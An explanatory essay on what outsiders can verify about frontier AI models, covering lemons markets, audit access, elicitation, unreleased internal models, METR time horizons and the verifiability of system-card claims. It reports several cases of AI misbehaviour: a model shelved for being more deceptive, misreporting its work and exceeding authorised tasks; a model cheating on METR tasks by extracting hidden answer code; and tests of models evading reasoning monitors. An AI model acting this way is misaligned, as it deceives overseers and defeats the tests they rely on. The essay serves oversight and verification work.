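# Information asymmetry between AI developers and the public: what outsiders can verify about frontier models

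## What developers know that outsiders do not

Information asymmetry exists when one side of a relationship knows facts that matter to the other side but that the other side cannot easily check. It exists between doctors and patients, between borrowers and lenders, and between the companies that train the most capable AI models and almost everyone else.

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. A small number of companies train such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each developer controls its models' weights, the very large set of numbers that training produces and that determines how a model responds. Other people use a model through a chat window, a paid interface for software, or a product that another business has built on it. Some are affected by a model without knowing it, as a job applicant may be when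 a model sorts the applications. Much of what all these people believe about the model comes from the developer.

### The market for lemons

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) is the best-known account of how hidden quality affects trade, and it uses the example of second-hand cars. Someone who has owned a car for a while has a good idea whether it is a bad one (a "lemon", in American slang), but a buyer cannot tell. Good cars and lemons therefore sell at the same price. The owner of a good car cannot get what it is worth and tends to keep it, so most of the cars on sale are lemons.

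Suppose, using invented numbers, that half the AI products on the market come from careful suppliers and half from careless ones. A careful supplier's product is worth 100 to a buyer and costs 80 to supply. A careless supplier's product is worth 40 and costs less than 40 to supply. If buyers could tell the two apart, careful products would sell for between 80 and 100, and both sides would gain. Buyers can't, so they will pay at most the average value, 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 40 = 70. At that price, careful suppliers lose 10 on every sale, so they leave the market. Buyers work out that only careless products remain, and the price falls to 40.

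Even if nobody lies, each careful sale that doesn't happen loses the 20 of value it would have created. If a share *q* of products is careful, buyers will pay 100*q* + 40(1 − *q*), which covers the careful supplier's cost only when *q* is at least two thirds. A mostly careful market can therefore last for some time and then fail when enough careless suppliers have joined that careful ones can no longer cover their costs.

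In Akerlof's own model, no cars are sold at any price, even though buyers value every car at one and a half times what its owner does. Quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. At any price *p*, owners offer only the cars they value at *p* or less, so the average quality on offer is *p*/2. Buyers value that average at 3*p*/4, which is less than the price, so they don't buy. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001), in its background paper to that year's economics prize, credited Akerlof and his fellow laureates with transforming how economists think about markets.

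Economists call this process adverse selection. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) expect it in frontier AI, because a responsible developer pays for safety work while a less cautious rival can make similar claims and spend less. This is an argument rather than a measurement, and some of the group work at organisations that assess AI models for a living. The AI market also differs from the used-car market in having a few well-known sellers with repeat customers. Akerlof listed brand names, guarantees and licensing among the institutions that limit the lemons problem. Brand names help because disappointed buyers can stop buying, but only if buyers can find out when a product is worse than claimed.

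### Quality that stays hidden after use

Buyers can judge the quality of many goods once they have used them. Economists call these experience goods, and wine is one example. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using them. Car repair is the usual example. The owner can tell that the car runs again, but not whether it needed the new part or only an adjustment.

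*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) sorts what can go wrong when customers rely on experts into undertreatment (the customer needed the expensive service and got the cheap one), overtreatment (the reverse) and overcharging (the customer needed and got the cheap service but paid for the expensive one). In the paper's model, market prices can keep experts honest if a few conditions hold. One is that either the customer can verify which service the expert performed, or a liability rule protects customers from getting too little. A customer who asks a mechanic for the replaced part can verify that he replaced something, but only a customer who can judge the part's condition will learn whether the job was necessary.

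In many uses, though not all, AI systems resemble credence goods, whose quality buyers can't judge even after using them. A user can see when code crashes, but can't tell from a summary of a long contract that it has left out a clause. People who ask a medical question usually do so because they don't know the answer. *Algorithmic advice as a credence good*, by Biermann, Horton and Walter, reports an experiment in which 1,263 people did an estimation task with advice from an algorithm and could not verify the algorithm's quality. The experiment covered only one narrow task, and people do learn something with repetition.

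In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) tested, among other things, how much people learn about the quality of AI systems. Participants worked through three tasks, one of which was spotting deceptive hotel reviews, over ten rounds. In each round they could hand the decision to one of ten AI systems, some of which were low-quality "lemons". Without any information about quality, people used the systems too little when lemons were rare and too much when they were common, and they learned little over the ten rounds. Seeing an accuracy score for each system, one of the two measures of its quality, helped them avoid lemons enough to offset a doubling in the number of lemons.

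Even participants who saw both measures did not make ideal choices. In the pool with the most lemons, they delegated only about 58% of predictions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and lost around 20% compared with delegating everything. The study tests only the buyers' side, because the experimenters set the share of lemons and good suppliers could not leave as they do in Akerlof's account. The experimenters also provided the scores, whereas sellers in the real market usually report their own.

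Besides adverse selection, which concerns what a product is, buyers face moral hazard, which concerns what the seller does unobserved. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) describes a case of moral hazard in the billing of language models. Providers charge by the token, a word or fragment of a word, and the same text can be split into tokens in several ways. If a model produces "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus", the provider could report four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and charge twice as much for the same word.

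Requiring providers to reveal the probabilities from which the model drew each token would make padded token counts harder to hide. But Artola Velasco and colleagues built an algorithm that still finds longer, plausible-looking token sequences at a profit. This shows that overcharging is possible, not that any company has done it. They propose charging by the character, which removes the provider's reason to cheat, so customers no longer need to check. It is rarely possible to remove the need for checking this way for larger questions about frontier models.

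No pricing scheme helps the job applicant either. She is an affected party, a person whom a model's output affects whether or not she uses the model. Because she isn't a customer, she can't refuse to pay or switch to another provider.

### What a developer holds

The things on the developer's side of the gap are fairly easy to list, and each of them would answer a different question.

- The weights. Whoever has them can run the model without the developer's filters, retrain it and study its internal activity.
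- The training data, which would help show whether a model had met a test's questions beforehand, and whose work or personal details went into it.
- Internal test results, including the unflattering ones and the conditions under which staff ran each test.
- Usage logs, meaning what people in fact ask the model to do and what it does in reply.
- Unreleased models. A developer may use a model inside the company, a practice known as internal deployment, while the public has no access to it or does not know that it exists.
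- The record of the company's own deliberations: who objected to a release, what the staff knew on the day, and whether anyone moved a safety threshold after seeing the results.

Brundage and colleagues add that developers know how they allocate computing power, and that their staff remember things an auditor would want to ask about in interviews. They also observe that outsiders can seldom tell from public information whether a developer softened or withheld a bad finding.

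Developers know more than outsiders because they have access to their models that outsiders lack, but they do not know everything about them. In *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*, Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023) doubted that even an earnest developer would find all of a model's important flaws.

### Good and bad reasons for secrecy

Some of this secrecy is justified. Weights and training methods are trade secrets that are expensive to produce, and a competitor could profit from even partial knowledge of how a model works. Developers also have security reasons for secrecy. A thief who copies the weights can keep the model permanently, and developers already withhold details of how someone might use a model to make chemical or biological weapons, since publishing them would help people who want to do so. Usage logs contain other people's medical worries and unpublished business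 plans, which the developer has no right to disclose.

Other secrecy serves only the company. Anderljung and colleagues pointed to tobacco companies, which for about fifty years hid data on the harm their products did. They also described the temptation to avoid running a test, since a company cannot disclose results it does not have. Brundage and colleagues add that a developer judges the safety of its own product while racing to sell it, and that safety teams can come under pressure to narrow their work or sign off early.

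In theory, suppliers should reveal their quality voluntarily if proving it costs nothing. The best supplier proves its quality, the second best then looks bad if it stays silent and so does the same, and this continues until only the worst are silent. Economists call this unravelling. As Erlei and colleagues recount, it often stops partway, because sellers choose what to show, delay bad news or obscure it with complexity. In frontier AI, outsiders can also infer very little from silence, because careful developers have good reasons to keep quiet too, and careless ones can cite the same reasons.

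A rough way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the reason would survive if the only reader were an inspector under a duty of confidence. Companies routinely open sensitive records to financial auditors and potential acquirers on such terms, so a trade secret is a reason to keep a document from the public and a much weaker reason to keep it from everybody. Embarrassment is a reason to keep it from the inspector as well. (The test isn't perfect. Every additional person with access to the weights is one more route by which they could leak.)

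### Two senses of "decision" and four kinds of claim

The phrase "frontier model decisions" can refer to a model's decisions in particular cases, such as refusing a request, ranking an applicant or deleting a file. It can also refer to the developer's decisions about the model, such as whether to train it, whether it is safe to release, and whether to loosen a safeguard. A release decision is supposed to rest on tests of what the model does, but the two kinds of decision still need separate checks. To judge the developer's decision, an outsider has to learn what the company knew at the time. The model's later behaviour is poor evidence of that, because a reckless release may cause no harm and a careful one may still cause some.

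The claims that outsiders might want to check are of four kinds:

1. Identity, or which model ran. "This answer came from the large model on your invoice, and not from a cheaper one."
2. Behaviour, or what a model does and can do. "This model cannot break into a well-defended company network without human help."
3. Reasons, or why a model gave a particular output. "The model turned down this loan because of the applicant's existing debts, and the applicant's postcode played no part."
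4. Conduct, or what the developer did and decided. "We finished our biological-weapons tests before release, and nobody changed the pass mark."

These claims differ in what evidence would settle them. An identity claim is about one computation on one occasion. A claim that a model *cannot* do something covers every prompt and tool that anybody might try, so a single counterexample refutes it, but no number of failed attempts quite proves it. A stated reason for an output can be false even when the output is correct. Claims about conduct concern past events, and the evidence for them is in documents and people's memories, so questioning the model won't uncover it.

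### Kinds of access, and the words for checking

How well an outsider can check any of these claims depends on what the developer lets them see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access, three of which take their names from software testing.

| Access | What the outsider gets | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Sends inputs, sees outputs | Test questions; hand-written attempts to make the model misbehave |
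| Grey-box | Some internals, such as the probabilities behind each word or the model's raw reasoning text | Attacks that use those probabilities as a guide |
| White-box | The weights and the model's internal activity | Attacks computed from the weights; study of internal mechanisms; further training to bring out dormant abilities |
| Outside-the-box | What surrounds the model: training data, code, internal documents, staff | Review of the data, the methods and the company's own tests |

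The types of access in the table do not all build on one another. Somebody with complete white-box access to a model still cannot read the company's emails or inspect its training data, so checking a claim about the company's conduct requires outside-the-box access. Casper and colleagues also described de facto white-box access, in which an outsider can run any analysis on the weights but cannot copy them. This arrangement answers part of the security objection.

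Developers have not always welcomed deeper access to their systems. When Google lobbied the European Union in 2021, it argued that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated.

Verification and evaluation are often confused. Verification means checking whether a claim is true. If a developer announces that its model refuses 99% of requests for help with writing malicious software, verifying the claim involves finding out which requests and which version of the model were tested, and whether the refusal rate really was 99%. Evaluation means measuring what the model does, whatever anyone has claimed about it. An evaluator might write new requests, disguise them and measure how often the model complies. Even if an outsider confirms the 99%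 figure, the model may still be dangerous, because the original requests may have been easy to recognise.

An audit is an independent examination that compares its findings with a standard. For frontier developers, Brundage and colleagues reserve the term for work by third parties with deep access to non-public information, and they propose four AI Assurance Levels to grade how much confidence an audit supports. Casper and colleagues use the word more loosely, for any structured evaluation meant to identify risks and improve transparency, including tests by people with only black-box access. An announcement that a model "passed an external audit" therefore means little until the auditor states their access and methods.

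## Why capabilities run ahead of outside understanding

Secrecy explains only part of the gap. Nobody has a full list of what the newest models can do, so outsiders would lack one even if every developer opened its files.

### Abilities that nobody specified

A frontier model learns its skills through training, whereas programmers specify directly what ordinary software does. The developer writes a training procedure that repeatedly adjusts the model's weights so that it gets better at predicting text and, later, at completing tasks such as repairing code. Some of the resulting skills carry over to tasks that were not part of the training, and the developer finds out which skills do by testing the model.

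Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that the model became skilled at breaking into computers through training in coding, reasoning and working autonomously, although Anthropic did not train it on security tasks. The overlap is easy to see in hindsight, since finding a flaw is the first step in both fixing and exploiting it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, which describes its capabilities, tests and safeguards at release, says that early signs during training pointed to strong general abilities. Anthropic's tests then showed that the model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that a software's maker doesn't yet know about, in major operating systems and web browsers.

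The UK government's AI Security Institute ran its own tests of Mythos Preview and also found it better at hacking than earlier models. Two years before, the best models could barely complete beginners' hacking exercises. Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks, though the testers had given it network access and told it to attack vulnerable networks.

Anthropic's own knowledge was incomplete too. Before letting staff use an early version of the model widely, it spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage internal systems. This was its first such review, and the model passed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, while staff were using the model under monitoring. Full access to the weights was not enough for Anthropic to predict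 what the model would do in long tasks on a live network.

### Elicitation

How much ability a test reveals depends on how hard the testers look. Evaluators call getting a model to perform as well as it can "elicitation". They may word the request more carefully, give the model tools such as a web browser, run many copies at once, or let it write more intermediate reasoning before it answers. None of these methods changes the model's weights, so users can keep finding new abilities in a model long after its release, even if the developer never updates it.

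Suppose, for illustration, that a model solves a certain problem in 2% of attempts and that a computer can check each solution. The model will usually fail a test that allows one attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. The real gain is usually smaller because attempts by one model tend to fail for similar reasons. Even so, a tester who makes one attempt and a user who makes 100 could reach opposite conclusions about what the model can do.

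In late July 2026, nearly four months after Mythos Preview's launch, Anthropic reported that it had used the model to discover cryptographic weaknesses. Willison (2026) noted that the company's prompts reminded the model to look for "genuinely hard findings" rather than easy ones, and that the company had spent $100,000 on tokens. Few outside testers could afford to repeat the work.

The amount of computing OpenAI uses for mathematics varies even more. In September 2026 the company claimed that a model had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* says that effort involved a large swarm of AI agents and reportedly used millions of dollars' worth of computing. Nearly all the results that OpenAI published the following month came from a single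 agent answering a single prompt, and the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. Because the problems were different, comparing the two efforts doesn't show how much the extra computing helped, but it does show that a test using one amount of computing may reveal little about what the developer can achieve with another.

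Spending more on an AI agent doesn't always improve its results. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, devised a measure called the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an AI agent and human experts achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports the first results, from a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve on an entry that people had already optimised heavily. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved speedups of about 1% and 1.5%, while METR estimated, very roughly, that human contributors spend $2,500 per percentage point. The expenditure horizons were between $0 and $3,300, and above those budgets humans achieved more for the same money.

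The claim that a model cannot do something is incomplete unless it specifies a budget, a set of tools and a date. The developer has the most computing power and the most practice with its own model, so it will often be the first to learn that such a claim is no longer true.

### Models in use before release

Outsiders can only test the abilities of models they can access. Developers can start using a model internally weeks or months before releasing it, and some models are never released. The dates below come from developers' statements and press reports.

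| Model | Use inside the company | Access outside it | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | From February 24, 2026 | April 7, 2026, for selected partners | 42 days for partners, longer for everyone else |
| GPT-6 Astra | By August 1, 2026 | Early September 2026 | At least a month |
| Anthropic's "Model 2" | Training finished in July 2026 | None by November 5, 2026 | More than three months so far |
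| OpenAI's mathematics model | By October 6, 2026 | None by that date | Open: OpenAI gave no release date |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Before September 28, 2026 | OpenAI shelved the October release | No end |

Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to organisations that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity work. It was the first model for which Anthropic published a system card without a general release, so most readers could study the test results but could not try the model. Anthropic said that its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own safety rules, had not required the restriction, so the company was free to decide otherwise.

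OpenAI's models have repeatedly made news before anyone outside the company could use them. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes running an internal model in February on ten research-level problems that leading mathematicians had set as a challenge. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* recounts how an unreleased model disproved a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős in May. The ten further results in that announcement came from what the company called "an internal version of Astra, our next major model", as quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Willison was writing about these results on August 1, about five weeks before GPT-6 Astra reached the public. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) covered the release in early September.

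On October 6, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results, generated by a model that the public still could not use. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company was working towards releasing the model but gave no date.

GPT-6.1 Astra shows why a delay can be a good thing. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October but announced on September 28 that it had shelved the launch. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests found the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond the tasks that users had authorised. If a developer released every model as soon as it worked, outsiders would know more about its models but would be less protected from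 their risks.

Including unreleased models can change estimates of how fast AI is advancing. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal research and published its findings on November 5, 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models that the investigation covered, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Their training runs finished between July and October. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's own index of capabilities had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The figure in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic did release, was 1.7. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR said its figure is higher because it includes the unreleased models.

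In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi argues that the public models alone fit a less alarming reading, in which Mythos Preview was a single jump and the pace otherwise stayed the same, but that the internal models rule this out. The numbers support him less firmly than he claims, because METR's 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes the earlier 1.7. Outsiders can't use the data to settle the question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most useful.

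Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged that it is difficult for outside observers and policymakers to get a strong sense of the rate of progress because most research happens inside the companies (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). The table above has the same weakness, since it contains only models that a developer chose to talk about or let METR see.

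### Tests that run out

Outsiders who get access still need a test hard enough to distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. METR's time horizon, introduced in 2025, quickly became one of the most widely quoted measures of AI progress, but it has recently run into problems because the test became too easy.

A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. METR collects tasks, mostly in software, and times people on them. It then records how often a model succeeds and fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that falls from near 1 on short tasks to near 0 on long ones. One way to write the curve is

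p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, b sets how steeply success falls off, and h is the horizon. When t equals h, the chance is exactly one half. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists some of METR's results: about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

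To locate the horizon h, METR needs some tasks that the model usually completes and some that it usually fails. Suppose that the longest tasks in a collection take 16 hours and a model completes 70% of them (these numbers are invented). The horizon is then longer than 16 hours, but how much longer depends on how steeply the curve falls beyond that point, where there are no tasks to check it. The formula gives about 37 hours if the steepness b is 1 and about 87 hours if b is 0.5, even though both curves pass through 70% at 16 hours.

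By early 2026 METR was close to this situation. Its 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours, and Lee quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In March, METR (2026) explained that its results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis. Correcting one curve-fitting mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on older models. In May METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had at the time.

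In a June evaluation, METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same software. Cheating here means exploiting a bug in the test or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's standard method counts such attempts as failures, which gives a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. Discarding them gives 71 hours, but it leaves no data for several of the longest tasks, and the confidence interval runs from 13 hours to 11,400, which is more than five years of full-time work.

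METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. When a model copies the answer, evaluators can't tell whether it could have done the task. METR also suspects that the exact wording of the instructions affects how often a model cheats. METR relied on the long-run trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond its rivals, so the outside check depended partly on the developer's own numbers.

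Developers also lack enough hard benchmarks to measure their newest models precisely. According to Rathod (2026), this is why Anthropic's estimate of how much its progress had accelerated with Mythos Preview ranged from 1.86 to 4.3 times, depending on where the analysts placed the start of the new trend. But a developer can still observe thousands of its own staff working with the model, which an outside tester usually can't do.

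METR has since replaced the set of tasks it uses to test models. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title ends with the words "and are getting harder to measure". The new set includes far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a press report that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that would take a person about a working week. Building a test from such tasks is expensive, because timing one person on a 40-hour task costs a week's skilled wages and open-ended work also needs human judges.

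Mathematics offers one way around the problem. OpenAI published many of its October proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, points out that anybody can download such proofs and verify them in minutes, whereas checking lags behind in engineering, biotechnology and defence. (Taylor helped to set up the US government's AI testing centre and now runs a company that develops AI with trustworthy outputs, so he has a commercial interest in verification.)

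A reader can't tell from a valid proof how the model arrived at it. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that OpenAI withheld the prompts. It quotes the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who would treat claims of one-shot solutions by a single agent as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results. OpenAI disclosed that it had posed about 4,000 problems, but Willison noticed that it had given no count of failures for the ten results it announced in the summer.

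### Judging AI by everyday use

Few people read benchmark reports. They judge AI by the chatbot they use, and for everyday questions it stopped improving noticeably some time ago. Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) cites a report that OpenAI was finding that better models made little difference to the average ChatGPT user. Someone who wants a film recommendation already gets a good enough answer. The largest advances of 2025 were in coding agents, programs that write and run software with little supervision, which most people, including journalists and policymakers, had no way to try. Over the year the longest time horizon METR had measured rose about fourfold, from 41 minutes to 2 hours 53 minutes, while much of the public discussion was about whether progress was slowing. Transformer's explanation is plausible, but it is an editor's argument and doesn't measure what people believe.

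Disagreement about AI can easily be mistaken for ignorance of what it can do. A person who has only asked a chatbot for recipes may not know that a model can work on a program for hours. Ramez Naam knows this well, and in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* he accepts that AI's abilities are impressive but argues that the benchmarks badly overstate what it can do in real work. Both might answer no if asked whether AI will soon replace most researchers. A survey could distinguish them only by first asking a factual question, such as whether a current model can complete a particular task, and then asking what follows from that fact.

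Specialists also misjudge the pace of AI progress, sometimes by underestimating it. Using data up to April 2026, a group of researchers forecast the length of task that models could do without a chain of thought, the intermediate text a model writes before its answer. Their median prediction was more than 7 minutes by 2028, and they expected 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, they report that Astra, released in September 2026, probably manages between 15 and 40 minutes, though it can do nearly all of their test tasks. According to Zvi, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's broader estimate for Anthropic is about 2, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3.

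Other forecasts were too high. Naam checks *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid progress, and extrapolations of METR's chart against data that OpenAI and Google have released on how their staff use AI. The length of real research tasks at OpenAI that models can complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the scenario or the extrapolations had implied. The forecasters who were too cautious and those who were too bold were mostly predicting different things. Scores on tidy tasks with checkable answers have risen faster than many specialists expected, but usefulness in messy work has risen more slowly than some of them inferred from the scores.

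### What users know and developers overstate

Outsiders sometimes know more than the developer, because someone who uses a model every day on a real job learns things that a test may miss. Lee observes that real tasks depend on other tasks and other people, that goals change along the way, and that colleagues may disagree about whether the result is any good. Witkin goes further in *Against the METR graph*. He calls METR's tasks contrived and its sample of human testers small and biased, and concludes that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. That seems too strong, since the measure has clearly separated successive generations of models, but METR itself had acknowledged that its tasks lacked many features of real work.

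METR's November update supports part of the criticism. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America reports that its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Users who complain that a model writes excellent code but has poor judgement may have noticed this before the testers did.

Insiders can overestimate what their models do. In informal polls, Anthropic employees with access to its strongest internal model reported being around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated the answers as very weak evidence, because employees had put little effort into them and an individual's speedup is not the same as the company's. METR itself estimated that the company had accelerated by a factor of 1.9. Developers also sometimes retract claims. eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’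 Math Problems* reports that OpenAI first believed its internal model had solved six of the ten First Proof problems, then withdrew one. And a company preparing to sell shares, as Anthropic was during METR's investigation, has a financial reason to let investors think its progress is fast.

Users' knowledge is scattered, however, because each user sees a few hundred conversations while the developer holds the logs of everyone's. Naam's case against the benchmarks depends on figures that OpenAI and Google chose to release, and he uses little or no data from Anthropic because it has not published anything as detailed.

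## What published documents allow a reader to check

Developers publish much of what they disclose about a model on launch day, in two documents. The announcement is for customers and journalists and gives a few headline scores. The system card is longer and should give the details behind them.

### What goes into a system card

System cards grew out of model cards. According to *MetaGAI* (2026), researchers proposed model cards in 2019 as structured summaries of a model's intended use, test settings, performance and limitations. A system card also covers the filters, monitors and tools around the model. The US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, groups both kinds of card with datasheets, which describe training data.

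The launch announcement for *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's latest flagship model, refers readers to the system card for details on safeguards against misuse in hacking, tests of whether the model stays within its instructions, and how well monitors can follow its written reasoning. OpenAI reported some unflattering results, including that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in tests that asked the model to evade monitoring.

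Many claims in these documents are scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. To produce a score, staff choose a version of the model, decide how long it may reason, put it in a harness (the software that supplies tools, memory and instructions), run it and mark the answers, often using another model. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that separate research teams at OpenAI calculate the scores and pass them to a central team for publication. Companies usually copy rivals' scores from public leaderboards. For one medical benchmark, OpenAI instead tested Anthropic's models itself and used its own GPT-5.4 to mark the answers.

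Changing any of these choices can change the score. OpenAI published Astra's announcement shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time on September 3, took it down, and republished it later that afternoon with some different numbers. Forlini compared archived copies. Astra's reported hallucination rate, a measure of how often it makes things up, was 4.2% at 2:23 p.m., 2% at 5:20 p.m., and 4.2% again by the next day. The announcement's score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on a hard mathematics benchmark went from 87.8% to 78%, then to 83%, and has since returned to 87.8%.

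OpenAI told Forlini that its changes were fixes, and that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the model version, the harness and the run. Some of the changes favoured Anthropic. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, was not surprised by such late revisions but wanted companies to explain what changed in the test whenever they revise a score.

A reader can't tell whether the move from 4.2% to 2% was noise. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers whom Forlini interviewed, pointed out that the system card gives hardly any detail about the hallucination test and omits even the number of questions. With *n* independent questions, the 95% margin of error around a rate *p* is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a rate of 4.2%, that is 3.9 percentage points with 100 questions and 0.4 points with 10,000. A second result of 2% would be unremarkable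 with 100 questions, but with 10,000 it would mean that somebody had changed the conditions.

### Counting the claims a reader can check

In *From Claim to Check* (2026), Chaudhury examined how often a reader can confirm a developer's claims using only what the developer released alongside them. The study scored 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model creators, using a six-field rubric designed for the study to assess whether an outsider could reproduce the result. Only 21% of the claims, or about 13, were directly verifiable. The main reasons for failure were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test procedure, and lack of access to what an outsider would need to repeat the test.

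Astra's announcement has examples of all three problems. It calls Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", which is too vague to test. It gives the hallucination rate without enough detail for anyone to repeat the measurement. It also reports a score of 2.4% (lower is better) on an "internal computer use safety benchmark", which outsiders can't run because OpenAI keeps it private.

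A claim that fails Chaudhury's rubric may still be true. Chaudhury acknowledges that the study is a proof of concept, so the 21% is a rough indication, not an estimate for the whole industry. Even if the 61 claims were a random sample of everything developers publish, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points either way. A stricter or looser rubric would also give a different figure.

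A larger study also found that most claims fell short, even by an easier standard. Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* graded 412 claims on a three-point scale. The claims came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford project that runs many models through the same tests. Mahule judged 38.1% of the claims well supported and 20.1% unsubstantiated, with the rest in between. Safety claims had the weakest support, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated. The two studies' percentages aren't directly comparable, because a document can support a claim well without giving readers what they need to repeat the test.

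Test settings are the most common omission. EvalEval, a project that collects published benchmark scores, finds that only about 3% of them come with complete documentation of the setup, which would include the prompts, the name and version of the harness, the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words, and the code. Most of these would fit in a short appendix and reveal nothing about how the developer trained the model, so trade secrecy is a weak excuse for leaving them out.

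Documents also go out of date, so someone who reads a system card months after a launch may be reading about a model that has since changed. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Murky State of Frontier AI Transparency*, an advocacy group's study of seven models from 2024, describes how companies updated models substantially while publishing little about the changes. When Anthropic released a much improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet under the same name, confused developers started calling it Claude 3.6.

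### One claim worked through: Astra and ARC-AGI-3

OpenAI wrote in its announcement that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". A model saturates a benchmark when it scores so close to the top that a better model could not score noticeably higher. The claim is unusually easy to check, because the organisation that built the benchmark ran the test and published the results the same day.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple two-dimensional games with no instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then reach the goal in as few actions as possible. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports tests of Astra in two harnesses, at six levels of reasoning effort. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features for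 managing context, which preserve the model's private reasoning between requests and compress long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

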